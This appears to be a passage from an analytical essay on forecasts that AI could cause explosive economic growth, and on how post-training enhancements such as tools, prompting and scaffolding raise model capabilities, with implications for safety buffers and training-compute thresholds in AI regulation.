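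The introduction instead gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, which is a stronger claim because it also requires the AI to be developed. Epoch's summary describes the odds both as "about even" and as "perhaps slightly better than even". Erdil and Besiroglu said they found the stronger claim plausible too, but the review argues only for the conditional claim, which assumes the AI is developed.

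### Hammond's critique and the economists' bottlenecks

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, a November 2023 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond called both Davidson's report and Epoch's review useful thought experiments with limited methods. He expected AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggled to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

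Hammond's main complaint was that explosive growth follows trivially from the chosen equations. In simple models of this kind, growth eventually fades if returns to scale are slightly too low and accelerates towards infinity if they are slightly too high. But the review's result does not depend on such precise numbers, because with β at 1 the exponent is 1.32, well above the required 1. As Davidson had pointed out, steady growth is what usually requires an exact value in these models.

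Hammond also expected the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Such a fall would undermine the research feedback but not the calculation based on cheap AI workers, which assumes no new ideas.

Another objection was that increasing returns in one firm might not carry over to the whole economy. A successful pizzeria can invest in making pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help make those. Davidson had already examined a model in which new firms absorb the increasing returns. It implied that the number of firms would grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson found this implausible and became only slightly more confident in steady growth.

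Hammond was more persuasive about China, which grew quickly from a low base. A poor country can copy technology and factories that already exist elsewhere, but a world growing at 30% a year would have to invent and build much of what it needed.

The best economic argument for bottlenecks comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose work Hammond quotes. When a sector becomes very productive, its prices fall and people spend more of their income on everything else. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Charles Jones put it. William Baumol described the basic effect in the 1960s, and it helps explain why televisions have become cheap while childcare has become expensive. Aghion and the two Joneses showed that growth could remain steady even if nearly everything were automated.

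Erdil and Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but explosive growth also depends on how fast output rises. With an elasticity of one half, growth reaches 30% if AI takes over about 12% of the remaining human tasks each year. The economists' argument therefore does not rule out explosive growth, but such growth would require very fast automation to continue into the hardest tasks.

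Hammond made the related point that consumers have limited time and may always want people to provide some services. By the review's calculation, output could still rise 3,200-fold if people insisted on human labour for 10% of tasks, with an elasticity of about 0.7. That figure is hard to take literally, since it far exceeds what the available land would allow without much greater efficiency.

### Epoch's own growth model

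In March 2025, Epoch released a model called GATE, which lets users change the assumptions and see the results. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases the supply of compute, adjusted for better algorithms. More compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output. Part of that output then funds more investment. GATE excludes technical progress outside AI, so it leaves out much of the research feedback in the 2023 review.

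Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year during automation, though Epoch advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that with GATE's default settings, growth could exceed 20% once AI could do 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% when AI could do between 50% and 70% of them.

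The model also predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. The model then predicted growth of 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive near full automation.

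These results are not fully independent of the original argument, because every version of GATE assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task, even the version in which investors doubt it. The model also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots and that a single planner invests for society's long-term benefit. Its ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accepted that the model might be wrong. The gap between ideal and actual investment is so large in the first year that the model's timing deserves little trust.

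Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 and co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. That April, they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they still expected explosive growth but thought the AI it requires was probably decades away.

### AI and economic growth up to 2026

So far, AI has affected growth mainly through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the American economy would have developed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which do not add to American output. The construction boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. These are total increases since the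 boom began, not additions to annual growth.

By contrast, an earlier calculation by Furman found that American growth would have been just 0.1% at an annual rate without data centres and information-processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But subtracting a category of spending from the total does not show how much the economy would have grown without it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributes less to growth after subtracting imports.

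Evidence that AI has raised productivity is weak. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found small effects so far and little or no use of AI at most firms. They attributed the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to earlier causes. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. A broader measure, which adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07%.

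Official figures may miss some of the gains. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that statistics had understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they left out most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country. It thought the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, a serious error but far too small to hide growth of 30%.

Forecasts for the near future are also modest. Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Potlogea and Ho report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over a decade. Neither forecast contradicts the 2023 review, which is about an economy in which AI can do nearly all work.

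Under the review's formula for partial automation, automating the first tasks raises output much less than automating later ones, so present growth is a poor test of whether AI could eventually cause explosive growth. With an elasticity of one half, automating the first tenth of tasks over ten years would raise output by 23%, or about 2% a year. Automating another tenth when only a fifth remained to be automated would quadruple output. Davidson accepted in 2021, though, that the lack of visible acceleration was a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades.

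A better test will come if AI becomes able to do about 30% of tasks, the point at which GATE predicts growth above 20%. If growth then stayed near 3%, either bottlenecks would be stronger than Epoch assumed or companies would be adopting AI much more slowly.

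## The December paper on improving models without retraining

Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one, for example by giving it a calculator. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much training compute would have to increase to match the benchmark gains from such post-training enhancements. Most of the enhancements they measured matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Adapting the model typically took less than 1% of the compute used to train it.

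The paper appeared on 12 December. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who had written the 2021 report on growth, wrote it with Jean-Stanislas Denain of UC Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch, and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks). They based their estimates on other researchers' published results, usually from the paper that introduced each technique, and ran no experiments themselves.

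### Enhancements and their worth in compute

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five overlapping kinds:

- Tools: further training teaches the model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: the user changes the text given to the model, for instance by adding solved examples or asking for a chain of thought.
- Scaffolding: a program around the model divides up a task, passes text between copies of the model and stores notes. AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop of this kind, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023.
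- Solution choice: the model writes several answers and some procedure picks one.
- Data: the developer fine-tunes the model on better examples, which sometimes come from a stronger model.

Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

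1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers used the training compute as efficiently as possible. Published papers rarely include all the information needed for step 3, so the usual method was to find a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower limit on the gain.

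Karl Cobbe and colleagues gave a clear example in 2021 using grade-school mathematics problems. They had a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters attempt each of 7,500 practice problems 100 times, and fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which solutions were right. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the copy rated highest. This method beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned to solve the problems directly.

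Both models had learned from 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, which makes the gain greater than 26. That figure matches the 6.7 billion parameters of the GPT-3 version in question, though the paper's own calculation divides 175 by 6, which would be 29. Each practice solution had about 200 tokens, so training the checker took:

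200 × 100 × 7,500 = 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of 300 billion

The system saves compute in training but takes more to run. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one. The small model uses a twenty-sixth as much compute per token as the large one, so each of the system's answers takes nearly eight times as much compute as a single answer from the large model. At 200 tokens per solution, the extra compute for running the system would exceed the entire saving in training compute after about 650 million questions. The July report's 300 million users would reach that number in just over two days if each asked one question a day.

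The paper's estimates for six other enhancements vary widely. Costs count only compute, with the one-time cost as a share of the original training.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
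| Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that tests and revises its own work | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Checker trained on human marks for each step | About 8, compared with an ordinary checker | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier tests; above 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
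| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Above 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the paper, gives a typical gain of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Some of the cheap techniques also needed a lot of human work. The step-by-step checker relied on 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours to produce even at five seconds each.

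### Problems with the measure

Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model, when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. They estimated a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, a set of difficult problems, which was the least believable of their numbers.

Davidson and colleagues got this number by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of its training compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Minerva's improvement equalled about six tenfold increases. But the largest PaLM had only 67 times the training compute of the smallest, so they had to extend the line at least four orders of magnitude beyond the data. They called some of these estimates implausibly high. A direct comparison is much safer. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the gain from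 fine-tuning was equivalent to more than a 67-fold increase in training compute.

The chain-of-thought estimate has a different flaw. On some tests, a chain of thought helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did, which implies a gain of about 9. But Google had trained both sizes on 780 billion tokens, or about 13 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20. The larger model was therefore weaker than it should have been for its compute, which inflated the estimated gain from the chain of thought.

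An appendix repeats the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, which were probably closer to the recommended ratio. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the method gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The newer tests involved less mathematics, which may partly explain why the gains were smaller than the original estimate of "> 9". The paper's main table still gives the original figure, and Davidson and colleagues rechecked only chain of thought on a second set of models.

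Selection probably inflated the other estimates too. Inventors tend to report the benchmarks on which their methods do well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they could find within each benchmark. Many of their numbers are lower limits, though, so some true gains may be larger. The evidence supports the claim that enhancements that need little compute can improve performance on favourable tasks as much as a several-fold increase in training compute, but it is too weak to establish a typical gain.

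The gains from separate enhancements may also not multiply when combined. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is a 30-fold gain from human examples multiplied by a 130-fold gain from human preferences. The models in that study differed in training compute by a factor of only about 130, so nobody had compared InstructGPT with an ordinary model that used 3,900 times as much. The study also scored models by judges' preferences, which the training aimed to improve.

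The benefits of combining improvements can be uneven. DeepMind made six successive changes to a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, and together they raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered the score when they were added. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining improvements generally brings diminishing returns, but said they had too little data to measure the effect.

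Larger models also tend to benefit more from the same enhancement, so a gain measured in a small experiment may be a poor predictor of the gain in the newest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate a similar problem for training methods. A technique might improve efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵ FLOP.

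The measure is meaningless for some enhancements. A language model with no connection to laboratory equipment cannot synthesise a chemical, however much compute its developer spends on training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, takes this objection further and places training on human preferences, reasoning and tools among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That seems too strong for tasks on which models can score both with and without the enhancement, but the objection is a good reason not to add up all progress after training in units of compute.

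### Safety buffers

The policy argument holds even without exact figures for the gains. At 1% of GPT-4's $50 million training cost, an enhancement would cost $500,000, and at 0.01% it would cost $5,000, so many more people could afford to enhance such a model than to train one. Some enhancements would help people do harm. Researchers had already built an agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory robots, and another that looked someone up online and drafted a personalised phishing email, though it made serious mistakes.

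Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities using the best enhancements available, and treat the results as a lower limit on what the model could do later. They also recommended leaving a safety buffer by applying protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and treating the danger threshold as met if it passed half the tasks.

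It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be because that depends on how much future enhancements will add, and Davidson and colleagues estimated neither their rate of improvement nor any ceiling. They suggested that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored customers and cut off dangerous uses. A developer that lets people download its model loses most of that control.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) extend the argument in *Position*, a June paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They describe three ways to make a system more capable without improving the underlying model: more inference compute, better tools and scaffolds, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. Each makes it harder for a developer to discover, before release, everything that others could do with its model. In one example, a new way of using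 extra inference compute let a model with only 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on its high setting.

They also cite the December paper as evidence that specialised data can match a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the main training run before fine-tuning. The paper's closest figure is Minerva's 1,700-fold gain from fine-tuning alone, which comes from the same unreliable line as the 1.2 million figure. The direct comparison supports only a gain of more than 67-fold, and Minerva learned from scientific papers rather than anything secret. This figure therefore does little to support their concern about restricted assets, though they acknowledge that such gains are very hard to estimate.

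Their practical proposals are more convincing. Developers could ask what a person with given time and resources could get a model to do, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. They could also retest released models whenever someone discovers a better technique. Goemans and colleagues thought forecasting the gains from extra inference compute looked promising, because researchers are beginning to find scaling laws for it. Gains from tools and scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, so the size of the safety buffer is partly guesswork.

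Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on the strongest models still matter, because many of the most impressive systems use them. They also want responsibilities for companies that build powerful systems on these models, and possibly monitoring by cloud providers. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

### Reasoning training and the 1% figure

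In 2023, Davidson and colleagues counted all training after pretraining as an enhancement, including the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT, which rewards a model for good answers. This reinforcement learning took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to produce reasoning models, and Goemans and colleagues describe post-training since late 2024 as increasingly "resource-intensive".

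Improving models without retraining has brought large benefits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not capture them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
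|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The two reasoning models had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. These figures do not give a compute-equivalent gain, because they do not include the training compute behind each score. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so not all of the difference comes from training.

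Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own capability index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. Epoch says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI did not release o1 until months later.

The claim that enhancements cost under 1% as much as training therefore no longer holds for post-training in general. It remains reasonable for prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning, the enhancements outsiders can most easily afford. Goemans and colleagues treat standard post-training as part of making the model rather than as an enhancement. A replacement percentage is hard to give because developers usually keep their training compute secret.

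### Thresholds based on training compute

Enhancements that take little compute weaken any rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. An enhancement with a gain of 5 could let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP match an unenhanced 10²⁶ FLOP model on the relevant task, while its training compute stayed well below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues wanted governments to supplement controls on large training runs with rules on how models are enhanced and used.

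More efficient training has since created a bigger problem for the 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

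backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models and leaves room for the largest to have used more. If the most dangerous capabilities still require those larger runs, monitoring would remain useful for longer.

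IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, but has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that rules should also consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold would bring many more models under regulation, but it would not solve the problem Davidson and colleagues identified, because people can keep improving a model after its developer has finished counting the training compute.
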